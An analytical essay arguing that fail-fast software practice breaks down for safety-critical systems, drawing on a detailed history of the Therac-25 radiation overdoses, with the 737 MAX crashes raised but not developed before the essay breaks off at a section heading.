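# Why failing fast and recovering does not work for safety-critical engineering: the Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

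## The reasoning behind failing fast and the conditions it needs

In fail-fast development, a software team releases early, accepts frequent small failures, and corrects them as they appear in use. Web companies made this normal in the 2000s and 2010s, and it works well for most of what they sell. The failure of a safety-critical system, such as a radiotherapy machine or an airliner's flight controls, can kill or injure people or do comparable damage. The reasoning that justifies frequent small failures on a website depends on conditions that safety-critical systems mostly do not meet. Two well-documented disasters, involving the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Boeing 737 MAX, show what happens when those conditions are missing.

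The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built and sold it to hospitals in Canada and the United States. Between 1985 and 1987, it massively overdosed six patients. Georgios Bakirtzis writes in Increment's *Responsible development for the physical world* (2021) that it was the first model in which software had full control of the safety mechanisms. Its operators did not know that it was giving overdoses.

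Boeing's 737 MAX airliner entered service in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted on readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and both times those readings were wrong.

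Safety engineers describe such accidents with terms that ordinary software work seldom needs. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident, such as a full-power beam with nothing to spread it. An interlock is a device that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action unless stated conditions hold. One example is the switch that cuts the power when someone opens a microwave oven. A single point of failure is one part whose failure alone can cause an accident.

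Reliability is also different from safety. Web companies mostly measure reliability, and that is usually enough for them. Reliability is how often a system does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from accidents. A radiotherapy machine that never switches its beam on is safe but useless. A program can also follow its specification without error and still kill someone because the specification was wrong. Bakirtzis attributes most of the software faults behind such disasters to wrong or incomplete requirements, and comparatively few to mistakes in the code. He adds that a system made of reliable parts is not necessarily reliable.

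### Components that stop

The phrase "fail fast" is older than the web and at first had a narrower meaning. Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, whose machines had to keep running when a part broke. A conventional system of the time failed about once every two weeks, and a simple fault could take ninety minutes to fix, most of it spent restarting databases and terminals. Gray (1985) explained in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* how Tandem had extended the time between failures from weeks to years.

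The design first divides the system into modules and makes each one fail-fast, meaning that it stops as soon as it detects an error instead of carrying on with wrong data. In Gray's software, each module checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and it signals a failure and halts at the first error. A spare module then takes over, within seconds for hardware and milliseconds for software. The system cancels any work the failed module left unfinished, and the spare starts that work again from the beginning. A customer at a cash machine notices a short delay at most.

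Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived all reviews and tests, which meant several thousand bugs in the four million lines that Tandem supplied. They did little damage because most were transient. These bugs caused failures only in rare circumstances, such as when events happened in a particular order (a race condition), and the circumstances had changed when the program tried again. In the one set of error logs that Gray examined for this purpose, 131 of 132 software faults went away on a retry.

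Retrying a failed transfer helps a bank because its computer can cancel the half-finished first attempt without leaving a trace. Nobody can undo a dose of radiation. In a radiation therapy machine, a fault that vanishes on the second try is about the worst kind to have, because the first try has already done its harm and engineers who look for the cause will probably find a machine that works.

Jim Shore brought the idea to everyday programming in *Fail Fast* (2004), which gives the example of a program that looks up in a settings file how many connections it may open. Suppose the developer mistypes the setting's name. If the program quietly falls back on a default of ten, customers experience unexplained slowdowns that take someone days to trace. If it halts with a message naming the missing setting, the developer can correct the mistake in thirty seconds. But for software in the field,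 Shore wrote, "a crash is never appropriate." He wanted a general handler to catch the error, report it to the developers and, where possible, go on with the next job. Stopping is harmless in this design, as in Gray's design with a spare module, because another part of the system keeps working.

Neither of them recommended releasing unfinished software. Gray advised customers who cared about availability to avoid immature products, after finding that new products still being debugged accounted for about a third of the failures in his data. Fail-fast components and fail-fast development are independent of each other. A team can spend ten years building a device full of self-checking parts, or release a new version every day of a program that hides all its errors.

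Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine. Bakirtzis distinguishes a fail-safe state, in which the system has failed but can cause no hazard, from a fail-operational state, in which it has failed but keeps working correctly. For a radiation beam, "off" is a safe state, and the hospital can repeat the missed treatment session. An aircraft in flight has no safe "off" state, so one of its computers may shut itself down only if another computer or the pilots can immediately take over and fly the aircraft in whatever condition the failure has left it.

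### Releasing early and correcting in use

Fail-fast development grew out of a change in how software reached its users. The essay *Safer, Not Later* (2023), by an engineer who took part in the change, describes how companies used to ship programs in boxes about once a year. Programmers wrote experimental code in the early months and spent the last months testing and fixing the program. Website users, however, get the new version whenever they reload the page, and a competitor can add a feature tomorrow. Six months of testing therefore made little sense, and companies built tools that let them release a stable version every day, including automatic tests, monitoring dashboards and switches that turn a feature on or off without a new release.

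Facebook gave failing fast its slogan, "move fast and break things." LeadDev's *Why you shouldn’t move fast and break things* (2024) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's explanation from a 2012 letter to prospective investors: "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Software Development Dilemma* includes an early Facebook engineer's recollection that he fixed a bug on his second day, in a programming language he had never used, and his manager told him to ship the fix to 25 million people. In 2014, Facebook changed the motto to moving fast with stable infrastructure. Zuckerberg's reason was that the company kept having to slow down to fix what it had broken.

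Failing fast relies on techniques that limit the damage when something breaks. In a staged release, a new version goes first to a small share of users and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. GitHub, a code-hosting service, has run old and new code side by side and switched over only when the new code did at least as well. Rollback means putting the previous version back. An error budget is the amount of failure a team allows itself over a set period. A team that promises 99.9% availability may be down for 43 minutes in a thirty-day month, and it keeps releasing until it has used up those minutes, then works on stability instead. Heidi Waterhouse, in Increment's *Everything is broken, and it's okay* (2021), counts rollback and error budgets as harm mitigation. Like seatbelts, they are meant to make a bad event less severe, on the assumption that it will happen.

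*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 people by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, shows how fast the cycle now runs. About 23% of respondents said that their organisation releases at least once a day. When a release damages the service, 21% generally have it working again within an hour and 56.5% within a day. Nearly two thirds said that more than 8% of their changes go wrong. DORA nonetheless calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because the best teams, about 40% of the sample, do well on both. The survey does not prove that releasing faster improves stability, since it relies on people's reports about their own teams, and skilled teams may do well on both because of their skill. But the results make it hard to argue that speed and stability are incompatible on the web. Stability here means that the service stays up, and the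 survey did not cover injuries.

AI has since sped up development. Engineers at the music service Spotify more than doubled the number of changes they merge each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reworked its testing, monitoring and rollback to cope. More changes bring more failures, and many in the industry accept that openly. One practitioner, writing on the blog The Agile Admin, compares this to not paying for a second data centre because an occasional outage costs less, and argues that accepting some failure in order to ship more is a net financial gain. That may well be right, but the argument holds only where failures cost money and little else.

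### The argument, premise by premise

The case for fail-fast development is stronger than its slogan, and it deserves to be set out in full.

1. However much a team reviews and tests, some faults will show themselves only in use.
2. Waiting does not by itself find any faults, and a fault costs more to correct the later it comes to light.
3. No single failure can do serious or irreversible damage (bounded harm).
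4. The team notices a failure, and recognises its seriousness, soon after it happens (prompt detection).
5. Someone or something can return the system to a safe state before the harm is done (timely recovery).
6. The team finds the true cause and removes it before the failure recurs (effective repair).
7. Minor failures share causes with major ones, so that counting and correcting them lowers the risk of disaster (informative small failures).

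Therefore a team that releases early and fixes problems found in use will end up with a better system, at a lower total cost, than one that delays release.

Premises 1 and 2 come almost word for word from *Safer, Not Later*, and they are as true of a radiotherapy machine as of a shop. Testing never finds every fault, and a finished program does not improve just by being held back for six months. In practice, people delay a release to do work such as analysis or further tests, and premise 2 is no argument against that. Since both premises hold, if the argument fails for safety-critical systems, it fails in one of the five conditions that follow.

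Defenders of the practice say that it requires harm to be bounded. *Safer, Not Later* recommends releasing as quickly as possible once a team has reliably limited the damage each release can do, and adds that breaking things may be acceptable but harming people never is. Zach Holman, then an engineer at GitHub, told colleagues to begin by identifying what they cannot break, and named billing code and the moving of stored data. So even an ordinary web product has parts to which the reasoning does not apply.

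Prompt detection requires noticing a failure and recognizing that it matters, and on the web these tend to happen together. A payment page that stops working produces error messages, a drop in sales and angry customers within minutes, and it doesn't take an expert to see that this matters. Physical injury can take days to appear, in a different building, and can look like something else. The Pragmatic Engineer's rule that you will not fix what you do not know is broken applies even more strongly when someone has seen the event and mistaken it for a nuisance.

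Whether recovery is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm happens. An hour is quick for a shop that loses sales minute by minute, but useless against harm that is complete in a second. The crew of an aircraft close to the ground has somewhere between a second and an hour.

Web practice makes effective repair look easier than it is, because a team can restore service by rolling back to an earlier version and diagnose the fault later. A machine that has had its fault since it left the factory has no good version to go back to. Gray summed up a further difficulty as "never change it and change it ASAP". Systems that change fail more often, yet many outages came from known bugs whose existing fixes nobody had installed. Hatton (2001), in *IEEE Software*, argued that repeats of earlier kinds of failure are very common in software-controlled systems compared with other kinds of engineering.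 If so, the assumption that a failure will not recur once it has been seen is weakest in software, the field that relies on it most.

The fifth condition is that small failures are informative, and people state it least often. Waterhouse comes close when she remarks that an aircraft with many broken call buttons may also be badly maintained in ways that matter, such as poor checks for cracks in the turbine blades. The condition often holds on the web because the small failure and the large one are the same event at different scales. A bug that stops 1% of customers from paying during a staged release would have stopped all of them the next day. Broken call buttons are much weaker evidence of a problem with the turbine blades. They may reveal a maintenance crew's poor habits, but a defect in the blade's design would not affect the buttons.

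Meeting one condition can partly make up for not meeting another. A company that is slow to notice a fault will survive if the fault does little harm. But when the possible harm has no limit, the other conditions have to hold before the first serious accident, and hold every time.

### A simple model of expected harm

A small formula makes the difference plain. It is an illustration and does not estimate the risk of any real system. Let h be the harm that a fault does each time it occurs, λ the rate at which it recurs, and T the time needed to detect, diagnose and correct it. The first occurrence does harm h. While the team is working towards a correction the fault recurs λT times on average, and does h again each time. So

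expected harm from one fault = h × (1 + λT).

The formula assumes that every occurrence is equally bad, that the rate stays constant and that the correction works. A faulty release on a shop's website might make sixty purchases an hour fail, each costing the shop $20. An aircraft fault might instead bring down an airliner with 150 people aboard about twice a year across the fleet.

| Fault | h | λ | T | Expected harm |
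|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop, slow repair | $20 | 60 an hour | 4 hours | $4,820 |
| Web shop, fast repair | $20 | 60 an hour | 6 minutes | $140 |
| Airliner, slow repair | 150 deaths | 2 a year | 6 months | 300 deaths |
| Airliner, fast repair | 150 deaths | 2 a year | 1 week | 156 deaths |

Repairing forty times faster removes 97% of the shop's loss, because almost all of the loss came from recurrences. The single failed sale that remains is worth $20. Speed of repair is nearly all that matters for the shop, and the people who built their working lives around it had good reason to. For the airline, repairing twenty-six times faster prevents 144 expected deaths, which is well worth doing. But 156 remain, and even an instant repair would leave 150. Those 150 deaths occur in the accident that reveals the fault, so no correction prompted by that accident can prevent them.

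Software companies do arithmetic much like the shop's. Google DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats unstable releases as a business cost and includes a sample calculation. With the inputs that Kodus' *DORA 2026* lists, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56 after adopting AI, and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure takes four hours to fix, at $100,000 an hour, so the yearly cost of failure rises from $1 million to $1.344 million. The calculation counts the extra $344,000 as a loss, as InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) reports, and sets it against a modelled first-year return of about $11.6 million. A sensible manager would accept the extra failures. The trade is fair because the gain and the loss are both in dollars and fall largely on the same company. In an aircraft crash,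 the passengers bear the loss even though the manufacturer had the gain.

Speed can still reduce the first term in one way, which is easy to confuse with fast repair. If a person or machine returns the failing system to a safe state before it does damage, h becomes small. Gray's machines do this when they cancel a half-finished transaction, and a pilot does it by regaining control of an aircraft after a malfunction. Such recovery would make failing fast defensible even for dangerous machinery if it worked nearly every time, including the first.

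### Whether the two cases are a fair test

One objection is that neither manufacturer claimed to follow a fail-fast approach. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited did not keep releasing new versions of the Therac-25 to see what would happen, and Boeing took the 737 MAX through certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration before it carried passengers. Neither company set out to learn from deaths. If both thought they were engineering carefully, we might learn something from their accidents about careless engineering or commercial pressure, but nothing about a philosophy that neither held.

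This is correct about the slogan, which can't fairly be blamed for either disaster; the Therac-25 accidents happened long before Facebook existed. But a company can rely on an argument's premises without ever stating the argument. Both manufacturers relied in practice on people to recover from a malfunction, the operator at the Therac-25's console and the pilots in the 737 MAX's cockpit. After the first accidents, both also acted as if they could correct the defect, now that it had appeared, while the machines stayed in use. They were therefore assuming the conditions of timely recovery and effective repair. Whether a machine meets those conditions doesn't depend on its maker's motto, so the two cases are evidence about them even though neither company used the slogan.

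Advocates of fail-fast development may also object that it was never meant for aircraft, and cite *Safer, Not Later* in support. They would then accept the main conclusion without explaining why it is true, and the explanation matters for any system whose risks fall between those of a web shop and an airliner. Someone might accept that harm in such a system has no firm limit and still expect good monitoring, a trained operator and quick correction to compensate. *Safer, Not Later* also complains that people outside engineering have taken "move fast" to mean that they need no safety mechanisms, so the restriction to harmless failures has not always been passed on with the advice.

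These two cases are limited evidence. People study them because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often operators and quick corrections prevent harm. They can show how each condition fails inside an organisation that was relying on it, and they are unusually useful for this because there was time to act in both. Nineteen months passed between the first Therac-25 overdose and the last, and more than four months between the two 737 MAX crashes.

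## How the Therac-25 reported massive overdoses as minor faults

The Therac-25 only partly met the condition of prompt detection, because operators noticed its failures but could not tell which ones were serious. The machine stopped and displayed a message whenever it detected a fault, sometimes dozens of times a day. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, a lethal overdose produced the kind of low-priority message that usually meant a slightly weak beam, and the display wrongly showed that the patient had received almost no radiation.

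There was never an official investigation of the accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which two computer scientists pieced together from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article that draws on interviews with hospital physicists, reports that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), disputed parts of that account but declined to say which. It also notes that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits.

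### Two beams and a turntable

A medical linear accelerator fires a beam of electrons at a tumour. Electrons do not travel far through the body, so for deeper tumours the machine fires them at a metal target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could produce either beam, so a hospital did not need a second machine.

In electron mode, scanning magnets spread the beam over the treatment area, and it goes straight to the patient. In X-ray mode, a metal cone below the target evens out the X-rays but absorbs a large share of them, so the machine has to start with an electron current some 100 times higher than in electron mode to deliver a useful dose.

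A turntable between the beam and the patient carried the equipment for each mode. One position held the scanning magnets, and another held the target and the cone. Both also had an ion chamber, which measures the radiation passing through it. A third position had only a mirror and a lamp, which showed the operator where the beam would land. It had no ion chamber because the beam was not supposed to come on there. The main hazard of such a machine is the X-ray current coming on with the wrong equipment in its path.

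Manufacturers had traditionally prevented this with electromechanical interlocks, which worked regardless of what the computer did. AECL's earlier Therac-20 had them, but AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The computer moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches, and allowed or blocked the beam based on that reading.

One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to the 1993 article. AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. It gave a probability of one in a hundred billion that the computer would select the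 wrong energy, and Leveson and Turner found no justification for that number.

### Six overdoses

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it. A smaller area may tolerate more, depending on the tissue. The doses below are later estimates, and nobody can establish the exact figures.

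| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost her breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Ontario Cancer Foundation, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima Valley Memorial, Washington | No figure; much lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and grafts; minor disability |
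| 21 March 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months |
| 11 April 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima Valley Memorial, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

The Kennestone patient felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible, and the patient's skin showed no mark. When it reddened, her oncologist at first attributed this to her disease or to a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back for more treatment on the same machine. About two weeks later, the clinic's physicist, Tim Still, noticed a matching red patch on her back, where the beam had left her body.

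According to Rose, Still stayed late that night and tried to make the machine produce such a beam. Each time he changed part of the prescribed treatment at the console, the safety system shut the beam off. The clinic's director of radiation oncology later said the staff were confused because they had never seen an overdose that large. Correct doses also redden the skin, so in the first days a massive overdose can look like a bad reaction to the right treatment. At Yakima, staff took more than a year to connect the first injury with the machine.

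### Tyler, March 1986

The East Texas Cancer Center had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before the machine's first serious accident there. On 21 March 1986 Ray Cox, an oilfield worker, came in for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads of electrons that day, over an area of 10 by 17 centimetres. He lay face down on the table. The operator left, closed the door of the shielded room and sat down at the console outside.

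The operator was experienced and typed quickly. Most treatments used X-rays, and from habit she entered "x" for the mode when she needed "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, which were right. The screen showed that the settings matched and that the beam was ready. She pressed "B" to turn it on.

After a moment the machine shut down. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. A sheet on the side of the machine described the malfunction as a "dose input 2" error, but the centre had nothing that explained the term. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display suggested the dose was too low, since it showed 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of output, when the operator had requested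 202. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The machine stopped again with the same code and the same reading.

Cox had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and had heard a buzzing sound. After eight earlier treatments he knew this was wrong, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed "P". This time he felt as if electricity were going through his arm and his hand were leaving his body. He reached the door and pounded on it. The operator could normally see and hear patients through a camera and an intercom, but that day the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

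A doctor examined Cox, found intense reddening, suspected an electric shock and sent him home. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, checked the machine's calibration and found it within specification. Staff then used the machine to treat patients for the rest of the day. Later simulations indicated that Cox had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, in less than a second and on a spot about a centimetre wide.

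Over the following weeks he lost the use of his left arm. The radiation had damaged his spinal cord, and he eventually became paralysed in both legs and unable to speak. Accounts differ on how soon anyone recognised the cause. Rose dates the diagnosis of radiation overexposure to a few weeks after the accident, but a timeline by Computing Cases, a teaching site on computer ethics, puts him in an emergency room with severe radiation sickness the next day.

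The day after the accident, the centre took the machine out of use for testing. Two AECL engineers tested it for a day but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Hager recalled AECL staff telling him that they knew of no earlier overexposures. Leveson and Turner find this odd, since the company had investigated the Hamilton accident months before. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm looked for one and found none. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April.

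### The edit that half the software missed

The Therac-25's computer switched rapidly between several tasks, which communicated through shared variables, places in memory that one task writes and another reads. The software did not properly synchronise the tasks. This allowed race conditions, in which one task changes a variable after a second task has checked it but before the second task has acted on it.

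Three parts of the program were involved at Tyler. A keyboard task recorded what the operator typed, a set-up routine prepared the beam, and a third task moved the turntable. The keyboard task set a flag to mark data entry as complete once the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. It also stored the chosen mode and energy as a code two bytes long. The set-up routine used one byte to look up the settings for the beam, and the turntable task used the other to position the turntable. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what happened from AECL's own description, which they say leaves some questions unanswered:

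1. The operator enters "x", and the keyboard task stores the code for X-rays.
2. The set-up routine reads its byte and loads the settings for an X-ray beam. It then starts to set the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. The operator presses the return key until the cursor reaches the command line, and the keyboard task sets the flag.
4. She notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line, all before the 8 seconds are over. The keyboard task stores the new code, and the screen shows electron mode.
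5. The set-up routine misses the change. It waits several times while it sets the magnets, and it should check for edits during each wait. But it checks only while a separate magnet flag is set, and the program clears that flag at the end of the first wait.
6. The turntable task uses the byte from the new code and moves the turntable to the electron position.
7. Once the magnets are set, the set-up routine finds the data-entry flag set and hands over to the next phase. It does not run again, so it never loads the settings for electrons.

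The beam then had the current for X-rays while the turntable held the equipment for electrons, and nothing spread the beam before it reached the patient. The software appears not to have checked that the beam settings and the turntable position belonged to the same mode. The program also treated the data-entry flag as proof that the operator had finished, although the flag recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point.

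The fault appeared only when someone edited quickly, as people do after filling in the same form hundreds of times, so practice made the accident more likely. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, and the company made quick editing easier by letting them copy values across with the return key.

### Why an enormous dose looked like a small one

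The operator might still have recognised the overdose if the display had shown it. An ion chamber measures radiation by collecting the electric charge that the radiation releases in a gas. Within the chamber's range, the charge it collects is proportional to the dose. Above that range the chamber saturates, meaning that much of the charge cancels out before the electrodes can collect it, and the reading falls far below the true dose.

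Computing Cases' *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools* explains that each ion chamber on the Therac-25 could measure only the intensities expected from its own beam. At Tyler, the chamber for the electron beam was in place when the X-ray current came through it, concentrated in a narrow column. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her textbook *Safeware*, concludes that the chambers could not handle such dense ionisation and so indicated a low dose. The mismatch between the current and the equipment in its path caused the overdose and also kept the machine from measuring it correctly.

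The machine had an automatic shut-off. Its software monitored each pulse from the ion chambers and cut the power after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. A fail-fast component should behave this way, but at this current, 0.3 seconds was long enough to deliver a fatal dose. Although three high readings could stop the beam, the code on the operator's screen covered both high and low doses, and the total beside it suggested a low one. A memorandum by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the program did not warn the operator when the ion chambers were saturated.

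### How harmless stops became routine

*The Operator Interface*, another sidebar to the 1993 article, describes two ways the Therac-25 could stop. A treatment suspend required the operator to reset the whole machine, but after a treatment pause she only had to press "P" to resume with the same settings. She could do this up to five times before the machine forced a suspend. The one-key restart had a practical purpose because, according to Computing Cases, the beam was regularly slightly out of tune and the software stopped the treatment each time.

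These stops were common. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. Rose cites up to four error messages a day at the Kennestone clinic. Even at that rate, an operator who worked 250 days a year would see as many as 1,000 a year. Some messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention the numbers, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. The FDA found nothing in either manual to suggest that a malfunction could put a patient at risk.

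An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Most had nothing to do with patient safety, and often the machine reported a low dose rate and she turned it back on. Her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Other clinics seem to have worked in much the same way. An anonymous radiation therapist told Computing Cases that an operator might deliver one prescribed dose in twelve instalments by clearing fault after fault, and that this sort of thing happened all the time, especially where managers wanted patients treated quickly. This is only one person's account, but it fits the operator's testimony.

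The Tyler operator had reason to press "P" after Malfunction 54 appeared. She had no document explaining the message, which was low-priority, the display showed an underdose, and earlier pauses had caused nothing worse than inconvenience. If the reading had been true, continuing would have been the right decision, since Cox would have received only 3% of his treatment. The machine failed so often and restarted so easily that this dangerous stop looked like all the others. At Hamilton, eight months earlier, the display had shown "no dose" each time the operator restarted the machine.

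The "P" key kept the previous settings, whereas a restart on Gray's computers began from a clean state. Pressing it at Tyler repeated the treatment with the same mismatch between the beam and the turntable, and Cox received a second dose. A forced reset would have made the operator enter the prescription again, and would at least have given Cox time to get off the table.

Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, recommends making it easy to reach a safe state and hard to do anything that could lead to a hazard. On the Therac-25, operators could turn the beam back on after an unexplained fault with one keystroke, while resetting the machine took much longer. She also argues that it is unrealistic to rely on operators to detect errors and recover before an accident, particularly when the machine gives them no means to do so. The operator at Tyler saw a false reading and an unexplained code, and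 could not see the patient.

### Tyler, April 1986

On Friday 11 April, four days after the machine returned to service, the same operator prepared to treat Verdon Kidd, a bus driver with skin cancer on the side of his face. Again she noticed that she had entered X-rays instead of electrons, and she moved the cursor up to correct the mode. She returned to the command line, saw that the beam was ready and turned it on. Within a few seconds the machine shut down with a loud noise and displayed Malfunction 54.

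This time the intercom was working, and she heard Kidd moaning for help and ran into the room. He told her he felt fire on the side of his face, and later described a flash of light and a sizzling sound like frying eggs. She immediately told Hager another patient seemed to have been burned, and he took the machine out of service at once. Kidd fell into a coma and died on 1 May. An autopsy showed severe radiation injury to his brain.

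The screen showed the same code that had led the operator to press "P" three weeks earlier. She responded differently in April because she could hear the patient, and perhaps also because she remembered Cox. Leveson writes that patients' reactions were the only real indication of how serious the machine's problems were.

The operator remembered exactly what she had typed. She and Hager stayed at the console after everyone else had gone home and, in Rose's account, retyped the prescription for hours until Malfunction 54 appeared. They worked out that the fault depended on how fast the prescription was edited. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. When an AECL engineer rang the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault, Hager told him to type quickly, and AECL then got a similar malfunction on its own machine.

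Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a Therac-25 Linear Accelerator* reproduces the procedure Hager wrote down. The operator enters "X", and the machine automatically selects an energy of 25 million electron volts. She moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen and immediately back up. She changes "X" to "E" and the energy from 25 to 10, returns to the bottom, waits for the ready message and turns on the beam. The display shows no dose for three or four seconds. It then briefly shows a dose rate of between 550 and 575 rads a minute, more than twice the 250 that the machine had set, before dropping back to zero. By then the machine has delivered about 25,000 rads at the original 25 million electron volts, not the 10 million shown on the screen.

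Even Hager, who was looking for an overdose, had trouble measuring it. His first reading was about 804 rads, but he then realised that his ion chamber had saturated too. After extending its range, he could say only that the dose was above 4,000 rads. Two days after the accident, AECL reported a measurement of 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam, about thirty times Hager's first reading.

No one showed that the Therac-25 could give an overdose until ten months after the first one, and the discovery was partly luck. The same operator had triggered the same fault twice within three weeks, at a hospital whose physicist was willing to spend his weekend investigating it. If the second accident had happened at another hospital, its staff would have had one unexplained burn and a machine that passed every test, as the staff at Kennestone and Tyler had before them.

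### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

A web engineer would probably see this as a monitoring problem, and modern monitoring would certainly have helped. According to Leveson, AECL had expected the messages that appeared at Tyler to be used only inside the company during development. An automatic alert could have sent the engineers the message and the preceding keystrokes on 21 March, and they might then have found the fault before Kidd's treatment.

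The other accidents would have been harder to catch. At Hamilton, the machine displayed "H-tilt", one of the messages that the operator in the lawsuit remembered as routine. A dashboard that collected dose readings from every hospital would have shown Cox's treatment at Tyler as an underdose, 6 units out of 202, among a great many real ones. The overdose had saturated the instrument that measured it, so more readings from that instrument would not have corrected the error. Software companies can usually trust their figures for failed payments because a failed payment does not damage the system that counts it.

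An instant and accurate alert could have stopped the operator from pressing "P" and spared Cox the second dose, but not the first.

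## Why correcting the Therac-25's faults one by one did not make it safe

AECL corrected the Therac-25 more than once between 1985 and 1987, but the machine went on injuring patients. The first repair dealt with a switch that nobody had seen fail. The next dealt with a real fault, but nine months later a different fault caused the last overdose. The machine's safety record improved only after AECL added devices that limit the dose whatever the software does. Outsiders had asked for one of these devices, an independent check on the turntable, in 1985, when nobody knew the cause of any of the accidents.

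### The microswitch at Hamilton

On 26 July 1985, a 40-year-old woman came to the Ontario Cancer Foundation's clinic in Hamilton for her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. After five seconds the machine stopped with the message "H-tilt" and a reading of no dose. Each time the operator pressed "P", it stopped again in the same way, and after the fifth stop it required a full reset. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. The woman had felt an electric tingling in her hip. Three days later she came back in pain with her hip badly swollen, and the clinic took the machine out of service.

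AECL's engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. Each switch supplied one bit of a three-bit code, and a single broken connection could make the code ambiguous. The engineers also found that the pin meant to lock the turntable in place could extend when the turntable was far out of position. Both were real weaknesses, and AECL removed them. The new position code still gave the right position if any one switch failed, and new software tracked the turntable as it moved.

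AECL then wrote to hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", meaning that the hazard had become at least 100,000 times less likely. Yet AECL admitted in its final report on the accident that it could only suspect the cause, and its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were inconclusive, according to Leveson and Turner. AECL had shown that a failing switch could cause such an accident, but it had no evidence that one had done so at Hamilton.

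Others proposed a repair that did not depend on the diagnosis. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a simple electrical sensor that would measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock in November. The clinic's lawyer asked for one again in January 1986, citing continuing trouble with the turntable, but AECL did not fit one. The regulator also told the company to make every dose-rate malfunction force a full reset. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three, which still allowed the second dose that Ray Cox received at Tyler.

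### How the claimed improvement hid the next injury

AECL modified the Therac-25 at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital on 5 and 6 September 1985. In December, a patient there developed parallel red stripes on her right hip. The slotted trays the hospital used to block part of the beam could have produced such a pattern, but someone had thrown them away by the time the staff judged the reaction abnormal. The staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause. When they learned that the woman slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes.

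The hospital wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986. The company replied on 24 February that no malfunction of the Therac-25 and no operator error could have caused the damage. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. But AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury the previous summer, and the Kennestone patient had sued the company. AECL told the FDA that it learned of her suit only in March 1986, but according to an FDA memorandum it learned of the suit in November 1985.

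The Yakima staff recorded the cause as unknown. In a report quoted by Leveson and Turner, their physicist later explained that after an improvement of five orders of magnitude, they did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned. The unproven repair therefore did further harm by removing the suspicion that might have led someone to the real cause. When a fix fails on a website, the team can see that the error count is still high. At Yakima, the only sign of failure was an injury, and AECL's letter gave the staff a reason to look elsewhere for its cause.

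### A key disabled with tape

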